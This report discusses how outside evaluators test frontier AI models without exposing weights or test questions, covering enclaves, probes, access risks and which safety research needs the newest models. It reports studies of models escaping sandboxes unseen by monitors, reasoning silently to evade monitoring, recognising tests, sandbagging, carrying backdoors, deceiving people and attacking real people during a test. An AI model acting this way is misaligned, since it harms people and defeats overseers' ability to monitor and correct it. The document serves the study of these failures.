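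An API can also return selected measurements, such as the log-probability of a named token or the activations of one layer. These make tests more precise but also give more information to anyone trying to copy the model. Charnock and colleagues warn that activations and gradients could help someone recover some of a model's parameters. The developer can reduce the risk by offering only a fixed set of measurements. *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* (Bucknall, Trager and Osborne, 2025) suggests that legal agreements could plausibly deal with the risk from log-probabilities, and that software might detect the systematic queries an extraction attack needs.

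Some tests need more freedom than a menu allows. For example, an evaluator may want to change the model's activations partway through an answer to see whether a suspicious pattern causes a behaviour or only accompanies it. The evaluator can write a program to do this, working with a mock model that has the same interface but contains no secrets. The developer's staff then read the program, run it on the real model and return the results. *Securing External Deeper-than-black-box GPAI Evaluations* (Tlaie and Farrell, 2025) uses the term "de facto white-box" for access that lets an evaluator run any process on a model without copying its parameters.

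A malicious program could hide pieces of the weights in its results, but limiting the size of the results makes this very slow. If each run returns at most 4 megabytes, a thief would need at least 250,000 runs to copy a one-terabyte model. Reviewing the code is probably the bigger burden, because engineers have to understand each program before they run it and review it again after every change.

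### Testing for deception with scores instead of activations

Suppose an evaluator wants to know whether a model's activations reveal when it is being deceptive. It has a million tokens of text in which the model is sometimes honest and sometimes not. For each token, the layer under study produces 10,000 numbers of 2 bytes each:

10,000 × 2 bytes × 1,000,000 = 20 gigabytes

The evaluator could instead have a probe run next to the model and return one 4-byte score for each token:

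4 bytes × 1,000,000 = 4 megabytes

The scores take up 1/5,000 as much space as the raw activations from this one layer. Under an outbound limit of one gigabyte a day, exporting the activations would take 20 days, while exporting the scores would use 0.4% of one day's limit.

A simple probe multiplies each activation by a number it has learned and adds up the results:

score = *w*₁*h*₁ + *w*₂*h*₂ + … + *w*ₙ*h*ₙ

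The *h* values are the activations, and the *w* values are numbers the probe learns from examples that people have labelled as honest or deceptive. This training can also take place on the developer's machines.

A score omits most of the information in the activations. In a toy model with two activations and a probe of (1, 1), the states (3, 0) and (0, 3) both score 3, although a different activation is nonzero in each. In a real model, the probe might give high scores to both lies and harmless fiction about liars. The evaluator could discover this by scoring some fiction, but only if it thought of that explanation. With the raw activations, it could look for patterns that nobody had predicted.

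An evaluator who receives only scores also can't try a new idea on old data. To test a different layer or a better probe, they have to ask the developer to run the text again. Nor can they confirm from scores alone that the developer used the right model or layer, whereas raw activations would allow some checks.

Scores can also reveal the activations themselves. In the toy model, a probe of (1, 0) returns the first activation exactly, and (0, 1) returns the second. An evaluator who could choose 10,000 such probes could recover every activation in the layer by downloading 40 gigabytes of scores. The developer therefore has to limit the number of probes as well as the size of each result.

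A compromise would be to return all the scores, plus the raw activations for the 1,000 highest-scoring tokens and for 1,000 random ones. That comes to 44 megabytes, about 0.2% of the full set. The evaluator could then examine what triggers high scores and compare it with ordinary text. The evaluator would still miss any deception that the probe did not score highly, unless it happened to be in the random sample.

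### How a secure enclave works

In the arrangements described so far, the developer can see the evaluator's questions and programs. A secure enclave can protect both sides. Trask, Messing and colleagues (2026), in *Double Blind Evals*, describe a procedure that uses PySyft, free software from the nonprofit OpenMined:

1. The developer and the evaluator agree on a test, and one of them rents an enclave from a cloud company.
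2. The enclave computes a hash of each layer of its software, a short fingerprint that changes if anyone alters the code. It signs the hashes with a key derived from secrets that the manufacturer built into the chip.
3. Each side checks the signature and compares the hashes with those of the software it expects.
4. The developer uploads the weights and the code that runs the model. The evaluator uploads its questions and test code. Both travel encrypted.
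5. Each side reviews and approves the other's code.
6. The enclave runs the test, sends the results to whoever the two sides chose, and shuts down.

The chip encrypts the enclave's memory with a temporary key that it destroys at the end. The cloud company could read the contents only by colluding with the chip's manufacturer or exploiting a flaw in the chip or its software.

Step 5 creates a problem because the code can be secret too. Trask and colleagues propose letting each side black out parts of its code if software confirms that those parts use only operations from an approved list. This is possible because even secret code consists of elementary operations, such as adding two tables of numbers, which are not secret. No operation on the list can send data out of the enclave, so an evaluator can be fairly confident that the hidden code does not leak the evaluator's questions, without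 learning how the model works.

Mathematical methods could in theory replace the special chip. Homomorphic encryption allows calculations on data that stays encrypted, but Tlaie and Farrell consider it far from ready for modern language models. A zero-knowledge proof can show that a model passed a test without revealing the model. Researchers have proposed ways to use such proofs in evaluations, but it is unclear whether they would work for the largest models.

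### The enclave trials

OpenMined first tried this with Anthropic and the UK's AISI in 2024. Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues report in *Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation* that they used GPT-2, a public model from 2019 with at most 1.5 billion parameters, in place of Anthropic's models, and five rows from a biology dataset in place of AISI's confidential questions. The enclave ran in Microsoft's cloud and combined a protected processor with an Nvidia H100, a chip for running AI models.

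The whole process took 28 minutes and 3 seconds with everyone on the same call. Moving the files, running the test and returning the results took 1 minute and 11 seconds, or about 4% of that time. People spent the rest writing, checking and approving the test. The evaluator could see the model's architecture, which did not matter for GPT-2 but would for a secret model. OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model* acknowledges that the trial did not protect any real secrets.

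A trial with real secrets followed in 2026. Isaac, Messing and Lum (2026) announced on 27 August, in *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations*, that outsiders had tested a Google DeepMind model without seeing its weights or showing Google their prompts. The model, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, ran on a single H100 GPU in Google's cloud. AVERI, an auditing institute, used unreleased prompts from AILuminate, a safety benchmark made by the industry consortium MLCommons. These prompts covered dangers such as weapons, cyberattacks and self-harm. Singapore's AI Safety Institute then ran its own prompts about content that would be harmful in Singapore.

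Google has not disclosed the model's parameter count. The chip has 80 gigabytes of memory, so at one byte per parameter it could hold at most 80 billion parameters. A trillion-parameter model would need at least 13 such chips. Trask and colleagues leave tests on clusters of enclaves to future work. Clusters also create new ways to leak information, because the timing of messages between chips can reveal something about the model.

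The protection for the evaluators' prompts was weaker than the word "double-blind" suggests. Some of the code that ran Gemini used Google's own private operations, and replacing them would have been too much work, so AVERI accepted that it could not check all the code. Google's services also signed and verified the report on what software was running. Defeating this check would normally require the cloud company and the chip's manufacturer to collude, but here the cloud company belonged to the same corporation as the developer. AVERI had to trust Google more than it would have had to trust an independent host.

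Half of the trial report's 30 authors are affiliated with Google, and most of the others work for organisations that took part. But they disclose these gaps, and their main claim is modest. The trial shows that a company will put a commercial model into an enclave with someone else's secret questions, but not that enclaves are ready for the most capable models, or for work with activations, since both trials involved only sending prompts and collecting answers.

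The computing overhead is less than 5%. Legal agreements and code review take far more effort, and Trask and colleagues hope to automate much of the checking. NIST, the US standards agency, plans to use OpenMined's software in research that will inform voluntary standards for such tests.

### Hiding the test questions from the developer

An evaluator has good reasons to hide its test questions. A test loses its value once a model has trained on it, and Trask and colleagues cite a 2024 study that found strong evidence of this kind of training in about half of 31 models. Questions about weapons or hacking can also be dangerous in themselves, and some may be classified.

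A developer that knows a test's method may adapt to the test even if it never sees the questions. Bucknall and colleagues compare this with Volkswagen, whose cars contained software that detected the official emissions test from signs such as the position of the steering wheel. The software then changed how the emission controls worked.

They define the conflict between the two sides precisely. Let *P* be the information a side wants to keep private and *R* the information it requires from the other side. With *D* for the developer and *E* for the evaluator, there is a "mutual privacy problem" when both of these overlaps contain something:

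*P*(*D*) ∩ *R*(*E*) and *P*(*E*) ∩ *R*(*D*)

An evaluator may need activations that the developer wants to protect. The developer may want to watch the tests to make sure the evaluator respects the agreed limits, but watching would reveal the test questions.

An evaluator using an ordinary API must rely on the developer's promise not to keep the evaluator's prompts. Bucknall and colleagues doubt that outsiders could verify such a promise. The makers of ARC-AGI, a reasoning benchmark, tested OpenAI's o3 on a "semi-private" set of questions and withheld their fully private set. In an enclave, the evaluator can check what the software will do with the questions before uploading them.

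This secrecy also keeps the developer from noticing prompts that look like a copying campaign. In the Gemini trial, AVERI's staff decrypted and judged the model's answers themselves, so the answers left the enclave. The two sides can limit the number of answers in advance, or have a program grade them inside the enclave and release only the scores. Automatic grading works for questions with clear answers but less well when an expert has to judge how dangerous a reply is.

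Hiding the tests from developers can also make the tests worse. After an early outside audit of one of its models, Anthropic said it could have helped the auditors find more worrying behaviour if it had known more about their approach. Bucknall and colleagues accept that developers often know best how to test their own models, but would rather give evaluators more information about the model than developers more information about the test, even if evaluators then have to rediscover some things developers already know.

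### Working on site or receiving the weights

On-site work suits evaluations that involve documents and interviews as well as a model. Charnock and colleagues list precautions from other industries, including rooms for reading documents, escorts, background checks and a ban on wireless connections for outside devices. *Frontier AI Auditing* suggests giving auditors monitored company computers.

It also borrows two practices from company mergers. A "clean room" is an isolated physical or digital space for studying another company's secrets. A "clean team" is a group of people who may read those secrets but stay out of decisions where the knowledge would create a conflict of interest. An evaluator on a clean team could study one developer's training methods but would not advise a rival on the rival's methods.

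In 2025, Tlaie and Farrell called on-site work the preferred format but "currently unfeasible" as an international system. Governments might regard foreign inspectors as spies, and AI has no counterpart to the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear sites. They thought voluntary visits could begin sooner, and evaluators have since begun working inside Anthropic and OpenAI. An international body with staff from rival countries would still face suspicions of spying.

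On-site work does little to hide the evaluator's questions from the developer, because the tests run on the developer's computers. It also takes up the time of the developer's staff, who have to supervise the visitors and find the documents they ask for.

Transferring the weights lets the evaluator run any test in complete privacy, but the developer can no longer control or recall the copy. Trask and colleagues know of no outside evaluator that has received a frontier model's unprotected weights to keep a benchmark secret. A transfer is probably easiest to justify for a government that wants to test a model on classified material and already guards secrets of similar value. Other evaluators can do nearly all their work through the other arrangements, although enclaves for the largest models are not yet available to them.

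### RUSI's Access–Risk Matrix

Hurel and colleagues published their Access–Risk Matrix through RUSI in May 2026 to help developers and evaluators choose safeguards. Each row is a type of access and each column is a risk. They rate a combination High if the attack would be much harder without that access, Medium if the access helps but is not the main route, and Low if it contributes only indirectly. The table shows four of the matrix's eight columns, with a dash where they gave no rating.

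| Type of access | Model theft | Accidental exposure | Stolen credentials | Access left open |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Queries and answers | Medium | Low | Medium | Medium |
| Reading the model's internals | High | High | Medium | – |
| Changing the model's internals | Medium | Medium | Medium | High |
| Configuration, such as system prompts | – | Medium | Medium | Medium |
| Training data | – | High | Medium | – |
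| Test data and results | – | High | Medium | – |
| Tools and outside connections | – | – | – | High |
| Computing infrastructure | Medium | Medium | High | High |

The ratings cover only how much a type of access contributes to an attack, not how likely the attack is or how much damage it would do, so two risks rated High can be very different dangers. For example, accidental exposure of test results and accidental exposure of a model's internals are both rated High, but exposing the internals could do more damage because they include the weights.

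Even that row is too broad to guide a decision about access. It gives the same High rating to reading a few activations through an API and to reading every weight, though the risk of theft is far higher for the weights. A developer that relied on that rating might refuse a request for activations that it could safely grant. The matrix also has no rating for a forgotten account that can read a model's internals, which is hard to explain because such an account is surely a risk.

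RUSI set the ratings using published research, known incidents and consultation with 39 experts, some from frontier developers. It held three online workshops between October and December 2025. Participants commented on drafts between the workshops, and they and other specialists reviewed the paper early in 2026. The paper does not record how far the experts disagreed. Hurel and colleagues expect to revise the ratings as evidence from real evaluations accumulates.

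Google supported the project and sells the kind of enclave the paper recommends. The paper states that its views are not necessarily Google's, and no rating obviously favours the company. Still, developers helped judge how dangerous it is to let others examine their models, and they have a stake in the answer.

The accompanying list of controls is more practical than the ratings. It divides the controls into technical, procedural and contractual measures and names who is responsible for each. Developers handle all the technical ones, such as enclaves, watermarks in a model's output and credentials that expire. Responsibility for most of the others is shared. For example, evaluators should have rules for storing transcripts, and contracts should require them to report a dangerous capability to the developer within an agreed number of hours.

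Hurel and colleagues consider permission to change a model's internals the riskiest type of access, because someone could plant a hidden behaviour that affects every later user. But their list has no separate entry for this kind of tampering. A simple safeguard is to let evaluators alter only a copy of the model on the developer's servers. The developer deletes this copy after the test and never releases it.

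### What secrecy costs science

Technical controls cannot make people keep secrets, so developers and research bodies also limit who takes part, what they see and what they publish. Each of these limits makes it harder for other researchers to check results, which science depends on.

Restricting membership reduces the number of people who could leak a secret and can keep out institutions with weak security, but it conflicts with the broad membership intended for the AI Safety Project. A group of five friendly countries might protect models better than a body with 50 members. However, the other countries would have to trust its findings without being able to check them, and some of those countries may have developers whose behaviour the research is meant to improve.

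Vetting means checking individuals or their organisations before giving them access. Hurel and colleagues recommend background checks for staff and a review of each evaluator's security. Such checks can miss leakers and reject honest applicants. Suppose one applicant in 1,000 intends to leak secrets, and vetting catches half of them but also rejects 5% of honest applicants. It would then turn away about 100 honest researchers for every leaker it stopped. That ratio might be acceptable for access to the weights but not for an ordinary API account.

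Dividing information among evaluators limits what a careless or dishonest one can reveal, but it can also hide dangers that arise when parts of a system work together. *Frontier AI Auditing* warns of "abstraction errors", in which auditors are right about the part they examined but wrong about the company's overall risk. For example, a model may refuse a harmful request in a simple chat but help with it when working as an agent with tools. If one team tests the chat and another inspects the tools, both may report no problems. At least one person needs to see enough of both to notice the danger, and that person is then a greater security risk.

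The main drawback of expiring accounts is that nobody can repeat the test later. If another researcher doubts a result after six months, the evaluator's account will have closed and the developer may have replaced the model. Charnock and colleagues argue that independent replication requires lasting access to the same version. A developer could keep a copy of each tested version and open a new short-term account when someone has a good reason to repeat the work. The stored copy would need the same protection as the developer's current models.

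Review before publication delays findings about models that change quickly. If a developer replaces its main model every three months, a 60-day review takes up about two-thirds of the time the model is current. Evaluators who expect an argument may also soften their conclusions before the review, which leaves no redaction for readers to see.

A contract can limit these drawbacks by listing what the developer may remove, setting a deadline and requiring the published report to mark each cut. *Frontier AI Auditing* proposes independent mediation for disputes about access, and a mediator could also settle disputes about redactions. It also suggests that AI auditors, like financial auditors, draw unfavourable conclusions when a company withholds evidence without good reason. Tlaie and Farrell add that confidentiality agreements should not weaken protection for whistleblowers.

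Bucknall and colleagues suggest a neutral intermediary that sees the whole evaluation and tells each side only what it needs to know. The intermediary could confirm to the public that a redaction removed a real secret and not an embarrassing result. Developers would have to give up some control over the process, and everyone would have to trust the intermediary. Because it would hold both sides' secrets, it would also be an attractive target for thieves.

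## Which safety research can do without the newest models

Every way of limiting access takes money or time, or makes research less open, so it matters how much safety research needs a developer's newest model. In 2023, Ho and colleagues thought researchers could develop evaluations and methods of red-teaming, which means attacking a model to find its weaknesses, through an API alone. They thought interpretability, the study of how a model works inside, would need the weights and architecture, but might not need the latest models, which are the most sensitive. If they are right, an outside institution could do most of its work without seeing the newest model's internals.

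### Where the claim comes from

Ho and colleagues cite one source for this, the 2022 book chapter *Structured Access* by Toby Shevlane of the University of Oxford. Shevlane proposed that developers let people use models without giving them copies, as OpenAI did with GPT-3. Outsiders could study a private model's internals by sending the developer a tool that automates the analysis. Or the developer could give approved researchers deeper access if they agreed not to share anything that would help someone rebuild the model. Shevlane left open how deep the analysis could go before it revealed too much, for example whether researchers could examine single neurons or only whole layers.

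The chapter's proposals would let outsiders study a developer's current model without holding the weights, which reduces the risk in a different way from using older models. The chapter does not say that older models are good enough, so Ho and colleagues' suggestion that they "may" be enough for interpretability research is their own judgement.

Shevlane also gives a reason to doubt it. In 2019 OpenAI at first released only the smaller versions of its GPT-2 model, because it thought they would be harder to misuse. The smaller versions were worse at nearly everything, not just at writing fake news. A small or old model used as a stand-in for a newer one may likewise lack the behaviour a researcher wants to study.

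Ho and colleagues' point about evaluations holds for building a test but not for using it to approve a release. To build a test of hacking ability, researchers write exercises, check that someone can solve them and work out how to score the attempts. Many models are good enough for this work. But to decide whether a new model is safe to release, researchers have to run the test on that model.

### Sorting the work

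The table sorts research by whether it needs a model's internals and whether its result depends on abilities that only the newest models have.

| | Older or open models are enough | Only the newest models will do |
|---|---|---|
| Outputs are enough | Building tests, trying out defences against distillation, first trials of secure enclaves | Dangerous-capability tests, studies of how new models behave in realistic settings |
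| Internals are needed | Studies of neurons in open models, models trained to misbehave | Checks for unspoken test awareness before a release |

Work in the top left cell rarely gives developers cause for concern. Jiang compared nine defences against distillation using two open models, and the first enclave trial used GPT-2, because the procedure mattered more than the model in both. Older models can still give misleading results, since a sandbox that contains a weak model may not contain a stronger one. AISI had accepted loose internet controls in tests of earlier models, and those controls failed with Mythos 5 in July 2026.

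Dangerous-capability tests belong in the top right cell because their purpose is to find out what a new model can do. AISI paused its riskiest cyber tests after the July incident. *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (AISI, 2026) reports that AISI could resume most evaluation work by 1 October, after making the changes it had promised. AISI could not have continued with older models instead, because their results would not show what a new model can do.

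AISI also studied why Mythos 5 had attacked real people. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) rebuilt the original test as a simulation and examined the model's actions and reasoning. Mythos 5 often claimed in its reasoning, on invalid grounds, that its targets were part of the simulation. It also often attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people. The abstract describes only behaviour and written reasoning, so outsiders could do this kind of work without access to the model's internals.

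The bottom left cell includes model organisms, which are models that researchers train to misbehave. A team might train a copy of an open model to do badly on a test whenever it sees a certain phrase. Because the team planted the behaviour, it can measure how often a detection method finds it. In December 2025 AISI published the results of an auditing game, in which one team prepares models and another tries to work out which of them have a hidden behaviour. The game compared ten methods of detecting sandbagging, where a model deliberately performs below its ability.

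Some audits fit none of the cells because they depend more on what the developer knows than on the model. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), written for METR, assessed Anthropic's argument using only the company's internal report. The reviewers could judge whether the reasoning was coherent but could not test the model themselves, and they called their review relatively lightweight.

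### Neurons in open models

The best recent test of the claim about interpretability concerns neurons. A neuron in a language model is a small unit that computes one number from its input activations, then adds a fixed pattern, scaled by that number, to the model's running calculation. Many researchers had given up on studying single neurons because one neuron could respond to unrelated things. For example, a well-known neuron in InceptionV1, an early image model, responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars.

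The usual explanation for why a single neuron responds to unrelated concepts was superposition, the idea that a network with more concepts than neurons has to represent several concepts with the same neuron. Researchers who accepted this had to train a second model to separate the concepts before they could study them.

In October 2026, Cammarata argued in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that the field had misread this evidence. Cammarata works at Goodfire, one of the outside groups now assessing OpenAI. According to *Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post claims AI models may be easier to understand* (2026), the cat-and-car neuron responds to a V shape that cats and cars share. In Qwen3-32B, an open-weight language model from Alibaba, Cammarata counted each neuron's positive and negative activations separately and estimated that about 90% had one main function, roughly 7% had two related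 functions, and 2% to 4% remained unexplained.

Many neurons that seem to mix topics started with a single topic and expanded from it. One neuron first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and eventually "do it yourself", which does not contain "iy". Cammarata calls the 90% figure preliminary, and it depends on how strong an activation must be to count and on what counts as one job.

In a follow-up, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) tested the idea more strictly on another Alibaba model, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a "mixture of experts" that sends each token through only a few of its many blocks of neurons. When they switched off the weakest 92.2% of the activations in the chosen blocks, the model's loss, a measure of its prediction errors, rose by only 2.9%. They also had AI agents write a short description of each neuron. A second model, given only the description,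 was 95% accurate at distinguishing a passage that would activate the neuron from a random one.

*Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026), an Anthropic paper from 23 November, examined what a neuron adds to the model's output as well as what activates it. Judged only by what activated it, as in the older method, one neuron in Meta's open-weight Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct seemed to mix unrelated concepts. It was active for a question about a password-cracking tool and for one about the author of a Gospel. In both cases it helped the model write "John", for John the Ripper and for the fourth evangelist. Across the cases Shone and Dunlap sampled, a neuron added two unrelated concepts at once about 1% of the time or less.

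The 90% and 1% figures measure different things. Cammarata asked how many functions a neuron has across everything it responds to, while Shone and Dunlap asked how many concepts it contributes at one moment. A neuron with five unrelated functions could pass Shone and Dunlap's test by performing one at a time. Still, researchers at two companies, using models from two developers, both found far less arbitrary mixing than superposition would predict. None of them needed a closed model, which is good evidence for Ho and colleagues' view that older or open models can support serious interpretability research.

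This is weaker evidence that the findings hold for closed frontier models. Cammarata reports similar results for models with trillions of parameters, including Moonshot's Kimi K3, but Tigges and colleagues give detailed figures for only one much smaller model. In *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, a post on the discussion site LessWrong, testingthewaters (2026) points out that nobody outside the developers knows whether the techniques work on models with secret architectures, but still considers it reasonable to expect some of the work to transfer. The developers could settle much of this by repeating the counts on their own models and publishing the totals, which would reveal little about how they built the models.

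Other researchers question how much the open-model results show. Chris Potts of Stanford University called Cammarata's essay little more than a hunch. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center estimated that people understand less than 0.01% of how a top model works. Hilton's estimate and the 90% figure could both be right, because someone could know what each neuron does without knowing what billions of them do together.

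### What changes with size

Few studies directly measure how an interpretability result changes as models grow. One is *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 28 November 2026), which extended the Goodfire test to 23 open models with 270 million to 35 billion parameters. For each model, it measured how many neurons have to stay on for each token to keep the loss from rising by more than 2.9%.

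In Google's Gemma 3, the share of neurons needed for each token fell with model size, from 37.9% in the smallest version to 21.5% in the largest. But the largest version has 36 times as many neurons, so the number needed rose about twentyfold, from 14,000 to 286,000. The small model's count would therefore seriously underestimate the large one's.

The number of neurons needed also grew at different rates in different model families. If it grows as a power of model size, then

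rise in neurons = (rise in size)ᵃ

and *a* follows from the smallest and largest model in each family.

| Family | Sizes (parameters) | Rise in size | Neurons needed per token | Rise in neurons | *a* |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 270 million to 27 billion | 100× | 14,000 to 286,000 | 20.5× | 0.66 |
| Qwen3 | 0.6 to 14 billion | 23× | 31,000 to 187,000 | 6.1× | 0.57 |
| OLMo | 1 to 7 billion | 7× | 45,000 to 105,000 | 2.3× | 0.43 |
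| Granite | 2 to 8 billion | 4× | 121,000 to 170,000 | 1.4× | 0.24 |

A trillion-parameter model is 37 times the size of the largest Gemma 3. It would need about 3 million neurons per token if Gemma's exponent held, and about 700,000 if Granite's did. These fits are crude because each uses only two data points, and the largest models are often mixtures of experts, which may scale differently. Even this simple measure becomes uncertain by a factor of more than four before the extrapolation reaches frontier size, although it changed in the same direction in all four families.

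The study also found a weakness in the Goodfire result. Tigges and colleagues did not count one block of neurons, which is always on. With that block included, the model they tested keeps about 18% of its active neurons under their rule, which is still a minority but more than twice the 7.8% they had counted.

### Lessons from models trained to misbehave

In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap also tested whether neurons in open-weight models are useful for safety work. The neurons generally detected harmful text better than a keyword search but usually worse than classifiers trained on labelled examples. Using neurons to steer a model's behaviour worked about as well as using methods that need training.

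The researchers then compared the neurons of models trained to misbehave with the same neurons before that training. The differences helped an auditor find hidden behaviours, including backdoors. They also tested methods of "unlearning", which is training meant to make a model forget hazardous knowledge, in this case about hacking. Most of the methods seemed to hide the knowledge instead of removing it. That matters to any developer relying on unlearning to make a model safe for wide release, and researchers could discover it without a frontier model.

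To apply the comparison to a closed model, an auditor would have to examine the neurons of both the finished model and an earlier version, so the developer would need to give access to two sets of internals instead of one.

A harder problem is whether a planted fault resembles a natural one. A model that researchers trained to sandbag on cue may do so through a simple internal switch, while a model that developed the same behavior over months of ordinary training might do so in a more diffuse way. A detector that finds the first could miss the second.

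Developers themselves use evidence from older models. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, argues partly from experience with earlier Claude models that its newer ones are unlikely to have severe hidden misalignment. It also draws on training processes that Anthropic deliberately made adversarial, but concludes from these only that such misalignment is "somewhat unlikely". One of the report's limitations is that relevant abilities and tendencies might change suddenly with scale. Anthropic therefore also tests each new model directly, which suggests that it considers evidence from older models useful but not sufficient for a release.

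### Newer models that show less of their reasoning

The strongest evidence against relying on older models comes from AISI. Developers often use one AI model to monitor another by reading the second model's actions and written reasoning. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that several of the properties that make this possible are weakening. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) add in the accompanying technical report, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, that some are weakening faster than they had expected.

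The Chinese news site 凤凰网科技's *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026) reports on an experiment that measured how hard a mathematics problem a model can solve without writing any working. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved problems that would take a strong competition student an estimated 40 minutes. The best earlier model that AISI had tested solved only problems that would take about 6 minutes.

That jump matters for any monitor that researchers developed on the earlier models. Suppose a harmful plan takes as much thought as a 20-minute mathematics problem. An earlier model would have to write some of the plan down, where the monitor could catch it, but GPT-6 Astra might work it out without writing any of it down. Mathematics is only a rough guide to planning, but a monitor's success rate on the old models would no longer be strong evidence of how well it works on the new one.

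In a second experiment, AISI told models to escape from a simulated sandbox while a monitor watched their actions but not their reasoning. In the weakest sandbox, a version of Claude Mythos 5.2 without its usual safeguards escaped unnoticed in 45% of the runs in which it tried. Earlier models had managed less than 15%. The model refused to try in 64% of its runs. If the refusal rate was the same in this sandbox, about 16% of all runs ended in an undetected escape:

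0.36 × 0.45 = 0.16

The monitor still caught nearly all the escapes that needed the most complicated actions. The newest model AISI tested, identified only by the code name DERWENT, reached 32%, well below Mythos 5.2. The trend is upwards, but the newest model is not always the worst, and researchers could not have predicted either model's figure from earlier models.

AISI's tests in these two experiments did not require access to model internals. Ho and colleagues were right that researchers can do a lot through an interface, but these tests required an interface to the newest models, and the sandbox test required a version that the public never gets.

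### Knowing about the test

Newer models also recognise more often that they are being tested. AISI found that a pre-release version of Mythos 5.2 considered the possibility that it was in an alignment evaluation in 96% of cases. Anthropic's own figures for four recent models, quoted in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026), are lower because they give only the share of audit records in which the model's internal activity linked awareness of a test to a particular choice it made.

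| Model | Share of audit records |
|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 32% |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 35% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 36% |
| Claude Mythos 5.2 | 43% |

Anthropic got these figures by having an investigator with interpretability tools read each record and a judge score the result. This work belongs in the bottom right cell of the first table because it needs both the internals and the newest model. Ho and colleagues did not include this category when they divided up the research. They treated interpretability as a slow science that could use models a generation old. It has since become part of checking a model before release, and that check cannot be done on an older model.

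Researchers could correct for test awareness if they knew how much it changes a model's behaviour. But cheema found little in Anthropic's report on Mythos 5.2 about the direction or size of the effect. Apollo Research and OpenAI measured it for o3 and found that removing the model's thoughts about being tested nearly doubled its rate of covert actions. Nobody knows whether that figure holds for a model more than a year newer.

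Findings that a problem exists seem to carry over between models better than findings about how often it occurs. Apollo Research has shown that several models from 2024 can deceive people in pursuit of a goal, including Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, whose weights anyone can still download and study. Järviniemi and colleagues found the failures of Mythos 5 in other developers' models too, though the failures were particularly prominent in Mythos 5. An outside researcher could reasonably use an older model to learn that a kind of failure exists and how to look for it, but would need the new model to estimate how often it fails.

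Researchers can sometimes wait for an open model instead of using the newest closed one, since open models have lately matched closed ones within months. For example, a university group studying how models come to reason silently could start once an open model can do it. Waiting doesn't help someone who has to decide about a release next week.

### Building a method outside and checking it inside

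An institution can develop a method on open models and ask for access to the newest model only at the end. As an example with invented numbers, suppose a team of four wants a probe that detects sandbagging in hacking tests.

1. The team takes five open models from three families, in a range of sizes. It trains a copy of each to do badly on hacking exercises whenever the prompt looks like a test, and keeps an honest copy for comparison.
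2. It develops the probe on four of the models. The numbers a probe learns fit only the model it learned them from, because every model has its own activations. What the team can carry over is the procedure, meaning which examples to use, how to pick a layer and where to set the threshold for an alarm.
3. It fixes the procedure and tries it once on the fifth model. The probe catches 90% of the sandbagging and raises false alarms on 5% of the honest runs. Had it failed, the team would have gone back to step 2 without involving a developer.
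4. It sends the developer its code and agrees what may leave the building. It also records in advance what result would count as success.
5. The developer trains a temporary copy of its newest model to sandbag in the same way. Over three days in the developer's office, the team's code builds a new probe and scores 200 sandbagging runs and 200 honest ones.
6. The developer deletes the copy. The team publishes its procedure and open-model results in full, with the totals from the session.

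Say the probe catches 160 of the 200 sandbagging runs, or 80%. The margin of error for a rate *p* measured on *n* runs, at 95% confidence, is

1.96 × √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*)

which here comes to 5.5 percentage points. The true rate is probably between 74% and 86%, so the probe really does work less well on the new model than the 90% it reached before. With only 50 runs, the margin would have been 11 points and the team could not have told. The number of runs therefore matters more than the number of days, and the team should settle it before the visit.

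If each run has 5,000 tokens and the code returns one 4-byte score per token, the developer releases only 8 megabytes of results, with no text for anyone to train on. The team spends three days with the secret model, which is 12 of its roughly 880 person-days in the year, or 1.4%. The risk does not fall by the same proportion, but the developer can closely supervise three days of access and could hardly do so for a year.

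After the session, the team knows that performance fell but not why. Finding out might require looking at raw activations or trying other layers, and the session is too short for either. The team can go back to its open models with the new result, or it can ask for a longer visit and give a specific reason, which a developer can weigh more easily than a general request for deep access. So far, the probe has only detected sandbagging that someone planted. The team also has to repeat the check for each major new model, given how much GPT-6 Astra's silent reasoning differed from that of its predecessors.

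### The case for research inside the developers

Some researchers would skip the outside stage altogether. Ho and colleagues thought safety research might go best close to where companies develop the models, because researchers there understand the systems and processes they are trying to make safe. Companies also need their own safety experts, and if an international project hired them away, the companies' models could become less safe even if the project did good research.

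The argument has grown stronger since 2023. AISI's *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026) says that risks now emerge earlier, during development. A researcher on a company's staff can study how its unreleased model behaves when writing the company's code, and can change the training when something goes wrong, neither of which an outsider with an open model can do. Giving a staff researcher this access also requires no extra copy of the weights.

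METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) shows how much outside researchers can learn from access to a developer's internal information. METR's staff examined how far AI is speeding up Anthropic's own research, and most of the evidence they found most informative was confidential. Anthropic removed most of that evidence from the published version to avoid helping other developers speed up. METR was free to state its main conclusions about risk and to disclose that it had relied on redacted material. Readers cannot check much of the rest, and METR says that much of the confidential evidence had several plausible interpretations.

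Critics of research inside the developers point to that dependence. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, argues that METR has too few staff, that it has close social ties to people at AI companies, and that Anthropic can revoke any authority METR has. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had compared embedded evaluators to the supervisors whom regulators place in banks, but a bank cannot remove its supervisors. Anthropic also had the right to veto publication of Jurkovic and colleagues' review. It did not use the veto or redact anything, and the reviewers changed none of their conclusions. That reflects well on Anthropic in this case, but a company's own employees would have even less protection if they found something embarrassing.

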